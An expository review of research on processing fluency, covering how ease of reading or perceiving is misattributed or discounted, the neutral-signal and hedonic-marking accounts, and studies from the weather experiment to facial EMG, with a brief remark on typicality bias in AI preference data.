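# Misattribution and discounting: why text that is easy to process feels good, and what happens when readers know why it is easy

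## Processing ease, attribution and discounting: the basic ideas

Processing fluency, or ease for short, is how easy or difficult it feels to perceive, read or understand something. Psychologists study it because it influences judgments that should rest on other grounds. For example, a reader who gets through a paragraph without effort may call it well written. Clear prose could explain the ease, but so could large print, a good night's sleep or having already read a hundred similar paragraphs, none of which is to the writer's credit.

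Readers can tell little from the feeling alone about which of these explanations is right. Schwarz (2010), in *Meaning in Context*, describes the opposite case: a reader who struggles with a text may be distracted or know little about the topic, the font may be hard to read, or the argument may make no sense. The struggle feels much the same in each case, so the reader has to interpret it. Schwarz argues that people mostly accept the first explanation that comes to mind and look for another only if it doesn't fit.

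Ease affects a wide range of judgments. In experiments that Schwarz reviews, people were more likely to accept "Osorno is a city in Chile" as true when the colour of the print made it easy to read. They found the saying "woes unite foes" truer than "woes unite enemies", which means the same but does not rhyme. They thought an invented food additive more hazardous when it was called Fluthractnip than when it was called Magnalroxate. But ease is only one influence among several. Forster (2015), in *Feeling the fluency*, points out that most people prefer the Mona Lisa to a stick figure, though it is harder to take in. Ease matters most when a decision is difficult or the person has little other information.

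### Where ease comes from and how researchers measure it

Perceptual fluency is the ease of identifying physical forms, such as the letters on a page or the outline in a picture. Higher contrast, greater clarity and longer viewing increase it. Conceptual fluency is the ease of working out what something means. It depends on how predictable the wording is, how well it fits its context and whether the reader already has the relevant concepts in mind. A proverb in faint handwriting is perceptually hard but conceptually easy. Schwarz and others treat the two forms together because both tend to affect judgments in the same way. Ease also depends on the reader's knowledge and bodily state, so the same page can be easy for one person and hard for another.

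Previous exposure is another source of ease. The psychologist Robert Zajonc showed in 1968 that people come to like a thing more after encountering it repeatedly, even without a reward. Several researchers have since proposed that this "mere exposure effect" occurs because repeated items take less effort to process, and people like what takes less effort. If so, anything else that makes processing easier should also increase liking, even at a first encounter, and Schwarz cites numerous studies in which it did.

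How fast someone processes something is different from how easy it feels, but experimenters have often measured the speed and assumed the feeling. *Conceptual fluency in inductive reasoning* distinguishes the ease of processing, the experience of ease and the judgment that may follow from that experience. In the experiment behind this distinction, people processed conceptually matching material more fluently, but their judgments of time did not differ significantly from other participants'. The researchers could not tell whether these people had not felt the ease or had felt it but not used it.

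Response speed can also be a misleading measure of how easy a word is to process. In *Disfluent, But Fast*, Bahník had people make decisions about invented words. They decided quickly when a word was easy or hard to pronounce, and more slowly when it was in between. A fast response may therefore mean that the difficulty was obvious. There is also more than one speed to measure. *Exploring "fringe" consciousness* (2004) describes an experiment in which contrast affected whether people detected a briefly shown word but not how well they identified it at longer exposures, while the font affected identification but not detection. The paper concludes that speed at different stages of perception contributes to the feeling of ease.

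Researchers can also ask people how easy something feels to process. Forster, Ansorge and Leder (2013), in *It Felt Fluent and I Liked it*, made images easier to process by showing a helpful cue too briefly for anyone to notice and by varying how long each image stayed on screen. Participants rated the easier images as easier and liked them more. The differences in liking were larger when the researchers sorted the images by how easy they had felt than when they sorted them by how easy the experiment had made them. Such ratings track real changes in the material. In *Everything's Relative?*, felt ease rose as display time went from 100 to 400 milliseconds, and it rose more sharply when the researchers removed visual noise from the image.

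Asking people how easy something felt has two problems. First, they may call an image easy because they like it, so sorting by felt ease does not show whether the ease or the liking came first. *Do I really feel it?* describes an attempt to avoid this problem by manipulating the feeling directly. The researchers told participants that skin conductance, a measure of sweating, was linked to ease of processing, then gave them false feedback about their own skin conductance. Felt ease and liking moved in the same direction, but participants rated both on every trial, which the researchers concede makes the two effects hard to separate. Second, *Conceptual fluency in inductive reasoning* raises the possibility that asking about ease prompts reflection that would not otherwise have happened. This is a problem for research on discounting because participants who start to think about the ease may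 also start to think about its source.

### Attribution, discounting and augmentation

Attribution means assigning a feeling or an event to a cause. It is usually quick and unreflective. Schwarz and Clore (2003), in *Mood as Information*, stress that people don't have to decide consciously that a feeling is about the thing in front of them. They treat whatever comes to mind while they consider something as relevant to it, unless some feature of the situation makes them question its relevance. This habit allows misattribution, the error of assigning a feeling to something that did not cause it. For example, a reader may find a sentence easy to read because they have seen it before, and take that ease as a sign of quality.

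Whether a feeling of ease is good evidence for a judgment depends on whether the thing being judged caused it. Ease that comes from well-built sentences is fair evidence about the writing. If the ease comes from the print or the music in the room, its source is incidental, meaning that it has no bearing on the judgment. Whether a source is incidental depends on the question. Large print, for example, is incidental when someone is judging the prose but not when they are judging the page design. Familiarity is harder to classify because it has no bearing on whether a text is accurate but may have some on whether it suits its readers.

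When people do think about causes, they weigh them against each other. Suppose Susan gives $25 to a cancer research fund. An observer might put this down to a habit of giving to charity. If the observer then learns that Susan gave because someone close to her had recently died of cancer, the habit will probably seem less important. Giving one possible cause less weight because another known cause already explains the effect is called discounting. Suppose instead that Susan had just lost her job. She gave despite something that should have stopped her, so the observer will give her generosity more weight than before. This is called augmentation. The social psychologist Harold Kelley described both principles in the early 1970s. He attributed discounting to uncertainty, because when several causes could each have produced an event, it is unclear what part any one of them played.

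The donation example comes from a test of that explanation by Shaklee and Fischhoff (1978), *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*. They gave 165 people descriptions of 24 everyday events and asked how likely it was that a given fact had contributed to each. Some participants read about one possible cause. Others read about two facts that were both true and might each have contributed. A third group read that one of the two had definitely contributed and judged the other. Adding a second possible cause made almost no difference, an average of .007 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning that the other cause had contributed lowered the estimates in 44 of 48 comparisons, by .120 on average.

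Shaklee and Fischhoff concluded that people look for one sufficient cause and then discount the rest, which they called the principle of minimal causation. They regarded this as a shortcut that can go wrong, because two causes may well operate together. Their participants made explicit written judgments about other people's lives, and people may explain a passing feeling differently. But if the pattern also holds for feelings, a reader who merely notices that the print is large may go on trusting the feeling of ease. To discount it, the reader would have to believe that the large print had made the reading easier, and might then give the prose too little credit.

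### The weather study

Most later work on feelings and their causes is modeled on two mood experiments that Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore published in 1983 as *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. People in a good mood tend to report being more satisfied with their lives. One explanation at the time was that a good mood brings good events to mind, and people judge their lives by what they remember. Schwarz and Clore suspected that people were basing their judgments on the mood itself. The two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when people learn that their mood has an irrelevant cause, because their memories would stay the same but the mood would lose its value as evidence.

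In the first experiment, 61 undergraduates sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room and described in detail a happy or sad event from their lives, supposedly to fill time during a test of memory for sounds. Beforehand, some were told that the room had made other students feel depressed and tense, some that it had made them feel elated, and some nothing about its effects. The design favoured the memory explanation, since everyone had just recalled a happy or sad event. Even so, sad participants discounted their mood when they could blame the room, and gave it more weight when the room was supposed to elate them. What they were told about the room did not affect happy participants.

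The second experiment used real weather. An interviewer telephoned students at the University of Illinois, pretending to call from out of town, either on the first two sunny spring days after a long grey spell or several days into a new run of cloud and rain. The interviewer did not mention the weather to one group, opened the call to a second group with "By the way, how's the weather down there?", and told a third group that the study was about how weather affects mood. All the students then answered questions about how satisfied they were with their lives. There were 84 participants, or about 14 for each combination of weather and opening.

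When nobody mentioned the weather, students rated their satisfaction with life 1.7 points higher on sunny days than on rainy ones, on a ten-point scale (Simonsohn, 2015, *Rain & Happiness*). When the interviewer asked about the weather first, the gap disappeared because ratings on rainy days rose, while ratings on sunny days stayed the same.

Simonsohn gives good reasons to distrust the size of that gap. It is larger than the difference of about 1.5 points that other research finds between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed. An Australian survey with 90,000 observations showed practically no effect of weather on life satisfaction, and the same was true of an American sample of a million, even on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season. Schwarz replied that the 1983 experiment was about the misattribution of mood and that the large surveys had not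 measured mood at all. Simonsohn agrees that the failure does not refute the theory. The 1983 experiment had only about 14 people in each group, so its numbers are weak evidence anyway. Later researchers kept the study's logic, which was to produce a feeling, give some people another explanation for it, and see whether the feeling still affected their judgment.

In both experiments, the other explanation worked only on bad moods. Schwarz and Clore first took this to mean that people look for reasons when they feel bad but not when they feel good, though by 2003 they thought their account of how moods direct attention had needed revision. This matters for reading because ease is hardly unpleasant, so a reader who finds a text easy may have no reason to ask why.

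### Why it matters for AI, and where the theories divide

Developers train AI models partly on preference data, which record the answer a rater chose from two or more. If a rater mistakes ease of reading for quality, the data include that mistake, and the model learns to produce more of what that rater finds easy to read. One possible result is typicality bias, a tendency in preference data to favour familiar, predictable text over equally good but less typical text.

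Whether raters could correct for this depends on what the feeling of ease is, and theorists disagree. As Forster explains, some treat it as an unspecific activation that takes its meaning from whatever the person is judging, while others hold that it is pleasant in itself. The evidence is mixed. Forster, Leder and Ansorge, in *Exploring the subjective feeling of fluency*, found that people rated things more positively when they felt easy, but not as more arousing. Forster's summary of the same work adds that there was no clear physiological reaction. If ease is a neutral signal, readers who have a good explanation for it should stop using it in their judgments, but if it is a small pleasure, they may still enjoy it even when they know where it came from.

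Researchers also disagree about the role of awareness. One view is that ease affects liking less once people become conscious of it, while Forster concludes from six sets of studies that people can report the feeling and go on using it. But noticing that a text is easy gives readers no grounds to discount the feeling unless they also know why it is easy. Even then, nobody can measure how much of the ease came from the print and how much from the prose. Readers who try to allow for the print have to guess, and may adjust so much that they rate a good paragraph lower than they would have if it had been in small type. Psychologists call this overcorrection, and they disagree about when it happens.

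## The view that ease is a neutral signal people assign to the question asked

The idea that ease has no fixed meaning comes from research on memory. William James wrote in 1890 that an image of a past event is only a copy until the person thinks of it as belonging to the past. Almost a century later, the psychologists Larry Jacoby, Colleen Kelley and Jane Dywan suggested how people take that step. They argued that the feeling of remembering is an inference, as Tam (2006) explains in *Fluency-Based Production and Memorability-Based Reduction of False Alarms in Recognition Memory*. When a word or a face is easy to process, the person unconsciously concludes that they have come across it before.

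Part of the argument was that memory and the feeling of remembering can occur separately. People with amnesia may retain knowledge but be reluctant to act on it, because it does not feel like something they remember. Healthy people sometimes feel sure that they have seen something that is new to them. Jacoby and his colleagues saw a parallel in Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer's 1962 theory of emotion, which proposed that people can interpret the same rush of adrenaline as anger or happiness, depending on the situation. Albrecht and Carbon (2014), in *The Fluency Amplification Model*, describe how memory researchers adapted this idea to ease of processing. In this version, easy processing first produces an activation that is neither good nor bad, and the person then assigns it to the most obvious source, usually the thing in front of them.

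### From an encounter to a judgment

The effect starts when an encounter with something makes it easier to process later. In 1981 Jacoby and Mark Dallas flashed words on a screen for 35 milliseconds and asked people to identify them. People were better at identifying words they had studied beforehand, even when they had studied each one for only a second, and the advantage lasted at least 24 hours.

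When the word comes up again, the person notices that it is easy to process but not why. This matters once somebody asks a question about the word.

The question then brings to mind a lay theory, an everyday belief about what makes thinking or reading easy. *Metacognitive Experiences in Consumer Judgment and Decision Making* (Schwarz, 2004) calls these beliefs "naive theories" and gives many examples. People believe, correctly, that familiar material is easier to process than new material, that a clear picture is easier to see than a blurred one, and that noise makes speech harder to follow. Which theory comes to mind depends mostly on the question. Someone asked whether a word is familiar will think of familiarity, and someone asked how long it was on the screen will think of time.

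Finally, the person applies the belief in reverse. They reason from "familiar words are easy", which is true, to "this word is easy, so it is familiar", which does not follow. Suppose a list of 100 names contains 10 famous ones, all easy to read, and 30 others that are easy only because the reader saw them yesterday. A reader who calls every easy name famous will be wrong about 30 of the 40 easy names.

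Schwarz adds that once people have explained a feeling one way, they stop using it to judge other things. His example concerns remembering, where ease and difficulty work in a similar way. Someone who struggles to name six outstanding new restaurants in Chicago could conclude that there are few of them, that their own memory is poor, or that they do not know the city. Once they decide that there are few, they no longer draw conclusions about their memory from the difficulty. If this is right, the order of questions should matter a great deal, because people would use the feeling to answer only the first. Schwarz acknowledged in 2004 that the evidence for this was limited. Researchers had shown that people stop relying on a feeling after explaining it by their circumstances or their lack of expertise, but nobody had tested the whole range of questions in one experiment.

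### One kind of ease, several answers

The best evidence for this account comes from experiments in which people mistook ease from one source for something else. In a 1989 study, Jacoby, Kelley, Judith Brown and Jennifer Jasechko had people read a list of nonfamous names, then pick out the famous names from a set that included some from the list. People tested a day later were more likely to call a nonfamous name famous if it had been on the list. People tested immediately could still remember the list and used it to rule those names out. The earlier reading made the names easier to read in both tests, but people mistook that ease for fame only when they had forgotten its source.

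Dawn Witherspoon and Lorraine Allan reported a similar mistake about time in 1985. Their participants saw words briefly and judged how long each had lasted. They gave longer estimates for words they had studied earlier, whether the actual display was long or short. This fits the account well, since people know that a longer look makes a word easier to read. But Matthews (2011), in *Stimulus Repetition and the Perception of Time*, found that immediate repetition made a stimulus seem briefer. This effect disappeared after a modest gap, and the results pointed in the opposite direction when people produced a duration themselves. Ease may lengthen apparent time when people can barely see a word, but repetition evidently affects the sense of time in other ways too.

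The 1990 study by Bruce Whittlesea, Jacoby and Krista Girard was the most informative of these because it tested the mistake in both directions. As Tam describes, participants in each trial saw seven words in quick succession, each for 60 milliseconds. Another word then appeared behind a visual mask that was either light or heavy, a visible but not obvious difference. Participants read the word aloud and said whether it had been one of the seven. They read words faster behind the light mask, and were also more likely to say that those words had been among the seven, whether or not they had been. In another experiment, participants followed the same procedure but judged how dense the mask was. They judged it to be lighter when the word had been among the seven.

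If having recently read a word really makes it look clearer, people may simply have been reporting what they saw when they judged the mask. This cannot explain their memory judgments, because the density of a mask does not change which seven words came before it. Schwarz also notes that the memory effect disappeared when participants knew that the researchers were varying the clarity of the words.

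In 1989, Jacoby and Kevin Whitehouse produced false memories without changing the display of the test word. Just before each test word, they showed the same word, a different word or a row of letters for 16 milliseconds, too briefly for participants to notice. People were more likely to say they had studied the test word when the same word had come before it. When the earlier item stayed on screen for 600 milliseconds, long enough for anyone to read, people were less likely to say they had studied the test word after seeing the same word than after seeing a different word or a row of letters.

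Other researchers have found more mistakes of this kind. In a 1988 experiment by Jacoby and others, people listened to sentences against background noise and judged the noise to be quieter when they had heard the sentence before. Michael Masson and Isabelle Caldwell had people complete sentences such as "An archer shoots a bow and ...", and found that the missing words, such as "arrow", later seemed to stay on screen longer or look clearer. Daniel Oppenheimer found that readers thought an author was less intelligent when the text had complicated words or an awkward font. The difficulty need not come from reading. Fritz Strack and Roland Neumann found that people rated names as less famous while furrowing their brows, a movement that people associate with effort.

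All these judgments went in the direction that a common belief would suggest. This fits the idea that people interpret ease through lay theories, but it doesn't show whether ease could also support answers that no common belief suggests. Most of the studies also asked about only one quality. Whittlesea, Jacoby and Girard came closest to showing that people can interpret the same experience in two ways, but they made the word easy to process by different means in the two cases.

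### The two-step model of liking

Robert Bornstein and Paul D'Agostino applied the same reasoning to the mere exposure effect in the early 1990s. *The Mere Exposure Effect in the Domain of Haptics* recounts that earlier theorists had explained the effect by two opposing processes. People like a new thing more as they get used to it, then like it less as they grow tired of it. This explains why liking rises and later falls, but it is harder to reconcile with the finding that exposure increases liking even when people don't know they were exposed.

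In Bornstein and D'Agostino's model, exposure to something makes it easier to perceive, and the person then looks for an explanation of the ease. If they do not know about the exposure and someone asks how much they like the thing, liking is the obvious explanation. If they do know, they can attribute the ease to the exposure and give the ease less weight. This could explain why the two researchers found larger increases in liking when they showed pictures too briefly for people to see.

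In Bornstein and D'Agostino's model, people can attribute the ease of processing a picture to liking it or to having seen it before. Someone who knows they have seen the picture therefore has a reason to distrust their liking for it. A simpler view is that ease makes a thing feel familiar and people like what feels familiar. On that view, knowing that they had seen the picture before would give someone a reason to like it.

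If people can read ease as either liking or memory, exposure should increase both, yet in many of these experiments people preferred the old pictures without recognising them. Mantonakis, Bernstein and Loftus, in *Attributions of Fluency*, describe one possible explanation, which is that people look at pictures differently in each task. People deciding which picture they like tend to look at it as a whole, but people trying to recognise one among many similar pictures search for a distinctive detail, and so may never feel how easy the whole is to process. Participants who had to justify their preferences, and so look at details, no longer preferred the old pictures. Participants who relied on a general sense of familiarity recognised more pictures the more often they had seen them. So the question may affect whether people feel the ease at all, as well as how they interpret it.

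The evidence that people misattribute ease to liking is weaker than the evidence for memory and perception. Mantonakis and colleagues report that Angela Lee and Aparna Labroo raised this objection in 2004. Lee and Labroo argued that support for the idea that people mistake conceptual ease for pleasantness came from experiments on judgments such as loudness and brightness, and that nobody had tested the idea directly on feelings about things. Their own experiments showed that conceptual ease could make people like a product less when the ease came with unpleasant associations. They thought this could be explained without misattribution, because thinking of one thing brings related things to mind, and these can be good or bad. Chenier's dissertation chapter on the two-step model also reports failing to find evidence for it.

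### Why surprise might matter

A further problem with the basic account is that people process almost everything around them easily without feeling that anything needs explaining. For example, meeting the clerk from a local shop on a bus may well produce a rush of familiarity, but seeing one's spouse in the kitchen does not, though few faces are easier to process.

Reading speeds also suggest that ease alone does not explain why people say "I have seen this before". If it did, they should read the words they call old faster than the words they call new. In 1985 William Johnston, Veronica Dark and Jacoby found that people read correctly recognised old words faster than correctly rejected new ones. But they also read old words they failed to recognise faster than new words they wrongly called old. Jacoby explained this by a second route to recognition, in which people recall the circumstances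 of the earlier encounter. When this recall fails, they may reject an old word even though it was easy to read.

Whittlesea and Lisa Williams proposed a different solution in 1998, the discrepancy-attribution hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, people continually compare how easily they process something with how easily they expected to, and look for an explanation only when the two differ. In their best-known experiment, participants studied a list of real words such as CURTAIN, invented words that are easy to pronounce, such as HENSION, and invented words that are hard to pronounce, such as STOFWUS. The participants then took a memory test that included new items of all three kinds. They read the new real words fastest, but wrongly claimed to remember 37% of the new items like HENSION, compared with 16% of the new real words and 9% of the new items like STOFWUS.

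Whittlesea and Williams reasoned that readers expect a word as easy to say as HENSION to mean something. When they find that it doesn't, they are briefly puzzled and take its ease as a sign of having seen the word before. CURTAIN and STOFWUS don't puzzle them, because CURTAIN is easy and has a meaning, while STOFWUS is hard and has none. Whittlesea and Williams found a similar result with invented spellings such as PHRAUG, which look like nonsense until the reader says them aloud and hears a real word. People wrongly claimed to remember 43% of these, compared with 19% of real words and 14% of ordinary nonsense words.

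Whittlesea and Williams then looked for signs of the mismatch itself. In one study, people judged items like HENSION easy to pronounce 91% of the time, almost as often as real words (99%), but judged them similar to English words only 57% of the time, against 84% for real words. *The discrepancy-attribution hypothesis* (2001) also extended the idea to material other than language, and concluded that noticing a mismatch is not automatic but depends on the attitude people take to the task.

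If the surprise account is right, ease that people expect should have little effect on their judgments. Mantonakis and colleagues conclude that people who know why something is easy to process experience no mismatch and so have nothing to attribute. This explanation of discounting differs from Bornstein and D'Agostino's two-step model, in which people have a feeling and then correct for it.

Kronlund and Bernstein (2006), in *Unscrambling Words Increases Brand Name Recognition and Preference*, applied the idea of surprise to liking. They showed students brand names and asked whether each had been on an earlier list and how much they preferred it to its competitors. Before half of the names, the students solved an anagram of an unrelated word. In one group of 52 students, this raised false recognition of new brands from 19% to 24% and liking for them from 3.95 to 4.02 on a seven-point scale.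 In another experiment, with 25 students and no earlier list, an anagram raised liking from 3.84 to 4.06.

Anagrams slow people down, so Kronlund and Bernstein argued that greater ease of processing could not explain the result. They suggested that the anagram looks hard, the solution then comes with surprising ease, and people mistake this surprise for a quality of the brand that follows. If so, the feeling need not come from the thing people are judging. But the differences were small, and each student had answered the memory question just before rating the brand, so some may have liked a brand more because they had just said they knew it.

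The greatest weakness of the hypothesis is that nobody can measure this kind of surprise directly. Whittlesea and Williams put test items at the end of sentences such as "The old priest gave the nuns his ...". People falsely remembered 8% of nonwords such as HENSION and 10% of real words that did not fit, such as TUNNEL, but 21% of words that did fit, such as BLESSING. Yet an ending that fits hardly seems surprising. Whittlesea and Williams replied that readers can be surprised by how well an ending fits if they have to pause before seeing it, and they later showed that the effect shrank without a pause. Tam points out that if researchers decide an ending was surprising because people falsely remembered it, no result can count against the hypothesis.

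Tam also ran four experiments to remove the mismatch. In two of them, some participants received false feedback on how they were processing the items, so that they would see HENSION as hard rather than easy. Another added a task before the memory judgment, and the last varied whether the items had a meaning. Tam concluded that surprise did not appear to cause the false memories. Tam proposes a simpler explanation, that people reject CURTAIN because real words are memorable and they would expect to remember seeing it. In this account, people have no such expectation about nonsense words, so they judge by ease instead, and HENSION is easier than STOFWUS. In further experiments that supported this explanation, people falsely claimed to have seen fewer new items when Tam made that kind of item more memorable.

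If Tam is right, the HENSION experiment is good evidence that people use ease when they have no better information, but not that the ease has to be surprising. Expectations may still matter in other cases, such as the familiar face on the bus, which is hard to explain without them.

### Brighter and darker

The strongest version of the neutral-signal view predicts that ease will strengthen whatever answer a question invites, so opposite questions should lead to opposite conclusions about the same thing. None of these studies tested that prediction, but George Mandler, Yoshio Nakamura and Billie Van Zandt did in 1987. They showed people irregular shapes too briefly for them to recognise later, then paired each old shape with a new one. Some participants were asked to choose the shape they preferred, others the brighter one and others the darker one. All three groups tended to choose the old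 shape. A shape cannot be both brighter and darker than its neighbour, so the exposure had apparently given people a feeling that fit either description.

John Seamon, Patricia McKenna and Neil Binder repeated the test in 1998 and got a different result. In two experiments, people asked to choose the brighter or the darker shape picked old and new shapes about equally often. People asked to choose the shape they liked picked the old one more often than chance, and people asked to choose the shape they disliked picked the new one. The last result is especially hard to reconcile with the strong version, because a neutral signal should have led people to pick the old shape as the one they disliked.

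Without the brightness and darkness result, the account loses its clearest evidence that ease is neutral. In Seamon's experiments, people were more likely to say they liked old shapes and less likely to say they disliked them, as one would expect if ease were mildly pleasant. The other findings still stand, and pleasantness alone does not easily explain them. A small pleasure would not obviously make a word seem to last longer or a mask seem thinner, but both effects would be expected from people's beliefs about what makes words easy to read. The weaker version, in which people need a belief that connects ease to the question, is also consistent with Seamon's result. People know that familiar words are easy to read, but they probably hold no general belief that both bright and dark shapes are easy to see. However, the weaker version cannot claim that ease contributes nothing positive of its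 own without another kind of evidence.

Albrecht and Carbon looked for such evidence in reactions to unpleasant things. Studies from the 1970s had found that repeated exposure made people like some things less if they disliked them at first, including certain abstract paintings and words with negative meanings. Albrecht and Carbon asked 35 people to rate how 60 photographs affected them, on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 6 (very positive). Just before each photograph, an outline of the same picture or a different one appeared for 7 milliseconds. Compared with a different outline, a matching one slightly raised ratings of positive pictures (from 4.99 to 5.08 for the most positive) and slightly lowered ratings of the most unpleasant ones (from 1.68 to 1.60). It had no reliable effect on ratings of neutral pictures.

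Albrecht and Carbon therefore suggested that ease amplifies a reaction people already have. This would preserve part of the neutral-signal view, since the picture, not the ease, would determine whether the judgment was positive or negative. But the negative result did not appear in their second experiment, in which 39 people saw the outlines for 100 milliseconds. Only the most positive pictures showed a reliable effect, with ratings rising from 5.37 to 5.45. The second experiment was not an exact repetition, because showing the outlines for longer may have changed what people noticed. Still, the negative result was a difference of 0.08 points and has appeared only once, so it is weak support for the idea that ease can make judgments more negative.

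### Everyday beliefs or learned associations

Even if people do interpret ease, researchers disagree about where the interpretation comes from. Schwarz argues that people already hold many beliefs about their own minds, some of which support opposite conclusions, and that which one they apply depends on the question or the situation. He and Piotr Winkielman showed in 2001 how easily this can change. They had people recall either 4 or 12 childhood events, expecting 12 to be difficult. They then told some participants, in a sentence or two, that unpleasant periods are hard to remember because people avoid thinking about them, and told others that pleasant periods are hard to remember because people do not dwell on them. Among those who had struggled to recall 12 events, participants given the first explanation rated their childhood as less happy than those given the second, although the difficulty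 was the same for both groups.

Christian Unkelbach argued in *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007) that people learn from experience what ease means. The truth effect is the well-established finding that people are more likely to believe a statement they have seen or heard before. Unkelbach proposed that easy statements are more often true than difficult ones in everyday life, and that people learn this connection as they would any other regularity. If so, they should also be able to learn the opposite connection. Unkelbach gave participants a training phase in which statements in easily readable colours tended to be false, and afterwards they took ease as a sign of falsehood. Participants trained with print colour also became less inclined to believe repeated statements, which are easy for a different reason.

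These explanations are hard to tell apart. A defender of lay theories can say that the training gave participants a new belief, much as Winkielman and Schwarz did with a single sentence. A defender of learning can reply that participants' existing beliefs must have come from somewhere, and years of experience with easy and difficult statements are a likely source. The explanations do differ on what it takes to change an interpretation. If the question determines which existing belief people apply, a new question should be enough. If people rely on what they have learned, they should need evidence that ease now goes with something else, and should return to the old interpretation when that evidence stops.

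*Repetition increases both the perceived truth and fakeness of information* (Olivier Corneille, Adrien Mierop and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that people rated repeated statements as more likely to be true, but also as more likely to be fake news when that was the question. This is the closest replacement for Mandler's shapes, because the same kind of ease supported two apparently opposed conclusions. Both sides can explain this result. Unkelbach and his colleagues say people have learned that true statements are often repeated, and so are fake stories on social media. Someone who prefers lay theories can say that the word "fake" reminded people of their belief that fake stories circulate widely.

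The fake news finding is less extreme than the one for brighter and darker, though. Calling something fake news partly means that it has been going around, and a feeling of having seen it before is reasonable evidence of that. So the finding shows that people can connect ease with either conclusion when they have some reason to, but it doesn't support the idea that ease will strengthen any answer even without such a reason.

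Rita Silva, Teresa Garcia-Marques and Joana Mello found in 2016 that people had more trouble learning to distrust ease when it came from repetition than when it came from the colour of the print. When the researchers varied colour and repetition independently in the same test, people who had learned to distrust easily readable print still believed repeated statements. This conflicts with the transfer that Unkelbach had found, and it counts against the assumption that ease feels the same whatever its source. Participants who could compare the two sources treated them differently, so they must have been able to tell them apart to some extent, whether or not they knew it.

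## The view that ease is pleasant in itself

Seamon's participants liked easily processed shapes rather than disliking them. The simplest explanation is that ease feels slightly good. Piotr Winkielman, Norbert Schwarz, Tedra Fazendeiro and Rolf Reber developed this idea in *The hedonic marking of processing fluency* (2003). Psychologists call it hedonic marking, meaning that easy processing is marked as pleasant.

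This view combines two claims that Winkielman and Cacioppo (2001) state separately in *Mind at Ease Puts a Smile on the Face*, that ease produces a genuine emotional reaction and that this reaction is positive. People then mistake the pleasure for their response to whatever they are looking at, and so rate that thing more highly. Schwarz and Clore proposed the same mistake in their weather study, but with a mood instead of a brief feeling of pleasure.

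### Why ease might feel good

Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004), in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, give several reasons why ease might be pleasant. Smooth processing means that the task of recognising something is going well, and that the person already has the knowledge to make sense of it. Winkielman and Cacioppo add that the pleasure may work as a reward, encouraging people to keep going until they understand what they are looking at.

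Another reason is safety, since a familiar thing is easy to process and has done no harm so far. Zajonc used to say "if you know it, it hasn't eaten you yet", as Schwarz and colleagues (2021) recall in *Metacognitive experiences as information*. *Fluency shapes evaluations*, a review by Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025), adds that easy processing saves energy, and describes theories in which the pleasure is a reward for correctly predicting what comes next. If those theories are right, readers would get a little pleasure from prose that matches their expectations.

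All these reasons link ease to something favourable, so ease should normally count in a thing's favour. If ease were a neutral signal, it could count for or against the thing, depending on the question. The two views therefore disagree most clearly about negative questions. When people are asked how ugly a picture is, they should rate a picture that is easy to process as uglier if ease is neutral, but as less ugly, or about the same, if ease is pleasant.

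### Prettier and less ugly

*Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Affective Judgments* (Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz, 1998) reports three experiments with 109 participants in total. In the first, people saw slightly degraded pictures of everyday objects such as a desk, a bird or a plane. Just before each picture, an outline of the same object or a different one appeared too briefly for them to notice. People judged a picture prettier after a matching outline, but the difference was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Other participants, who pressed a key as soon as they recognised the object, were faster after a matching outline, which confirmed that it made the picture easier to process.

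The second experiment used circles that stood out more or less clearly from their background. The clearer the circle, the prettier people judged it, or the less ugly if they were asked about ugliness. The third showed black-and-white patterns of squares for different lengths of time. People liked the patterns more and disliked them less when they saw them for longer.

These results fit hedonic marking, but they have two weaknesses. First, Albrecht and Carbon point out that it is odd to ask whether a circle is pretty. Participants with nothing else to go on may have noticed the differences in contrast and based their answers on them. Second, Mandler and his colleagues had argued in 1987 that disliking is often just the absence of liking. People asked a negative question, such as how ugly a pattern is, may therefore first decide how pretty it is and then reverse the answer. If so, they were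 in effect answering a positive question, and a neutral signal would produce the same results.

### Smiles too small to see

Winkielman and John Cacioppo designed two studies to get around this problem. They drew on research suggesting that positive and negative reactions depend on partly separate systems in the brain. On an ordinary scale from bad to good, a higher rating could mean more pleasure, less displeasure or both. They therefore had some people report only positive reactions, on a scale that started at "no positive reaction", and others report only negative ones. The second group therefore made no obvious liking judgment that could be reversed.

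They also recorded electrical activity in the face. Pleasant things slightly activate the cheek muscle used in smiling, and unpleasant things activate the brow muscle used in frowning. Electrodes can pick up this activity even when the face does not visibly move. If ease were only a neutral signal that people interpret when they answer a question, it should affect their ratings but not these muscles.

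In the first study, 16 students looked at 20 line drawings of neutral objects, such as a horse or a house. The researchers had covered the drawings in small dots to make them harder to recognise. A matching or mismatching outline appeared for about 16 milliseconds before each drawing. The drawing then stayed on screen for 600 milliseconds, and six seconds later the student rated their reaction from 1 to 4. The researchers told the students the study was about how the body and brain respond to things, to keep them from thinking about their faces.

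Students who reported positive reactions gave the easier drawings an average of 2.46 and the harder ones 2.19, and their smiling muscles were more active after the easier ones. Students who reported negative reactions rated the two kinds about the same. This counts against the neutral view, because if it were right, these students would have reported stronger negative reactions to the easier drawings.

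In the second study, 22 students saw drawings for 300, 500, 700 or 900 milliseconds and rated them on a single scale from "I don't like it at all" to "I like it a lot". Liking and activity in the smiling muscle both rose with viewing time. Activity in the frowning muscle did not change reliably in either study.

The timing helps to rule out the explanation that the students smiled faintly because they were about to give a good rating. The muscle effect appeared only in the first moments after the drawing disappeared, while the students gave their ratings 6 seconds later in the first study and 15 seconds later in the second. The students also said they had not noticed the outlines or the differences in viewing time, so they were probably not trying to produce the result the researchers wanted.

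In the first study, however, students who were watching for negative reactions did not smile more at the easier drawings. If ease automatically produces pleasure, it should have done so whatever they were watching for. Winkielman and Cacioppo suggest that the reaction is so weak that it may show in the face only when people are monitoring their feelings and consider the pleasure relevant. This is possible, but it makes the pleasure depend partly on what people are asked, and on the neutral view the whole effect depends on that. Each group also had only eight students, too few to be confident that the negative group had no reaction at all.

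Later studies found similar activity in the smiling muscle when researchers made things easier to process by repeating them or making them more typical of their kind. Schwarz and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sascha Topolinski and others in which harder material activated the frowning muscle. Forster and colleagues' results were less clear. People rated easier images more positively but did not report feeling any better, and the physical signs of pleasure were slight. Either the pleasure is too faint to notice, or people experience it as a quality of the image rather than as their own feeling.

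### Ease as an amplifier

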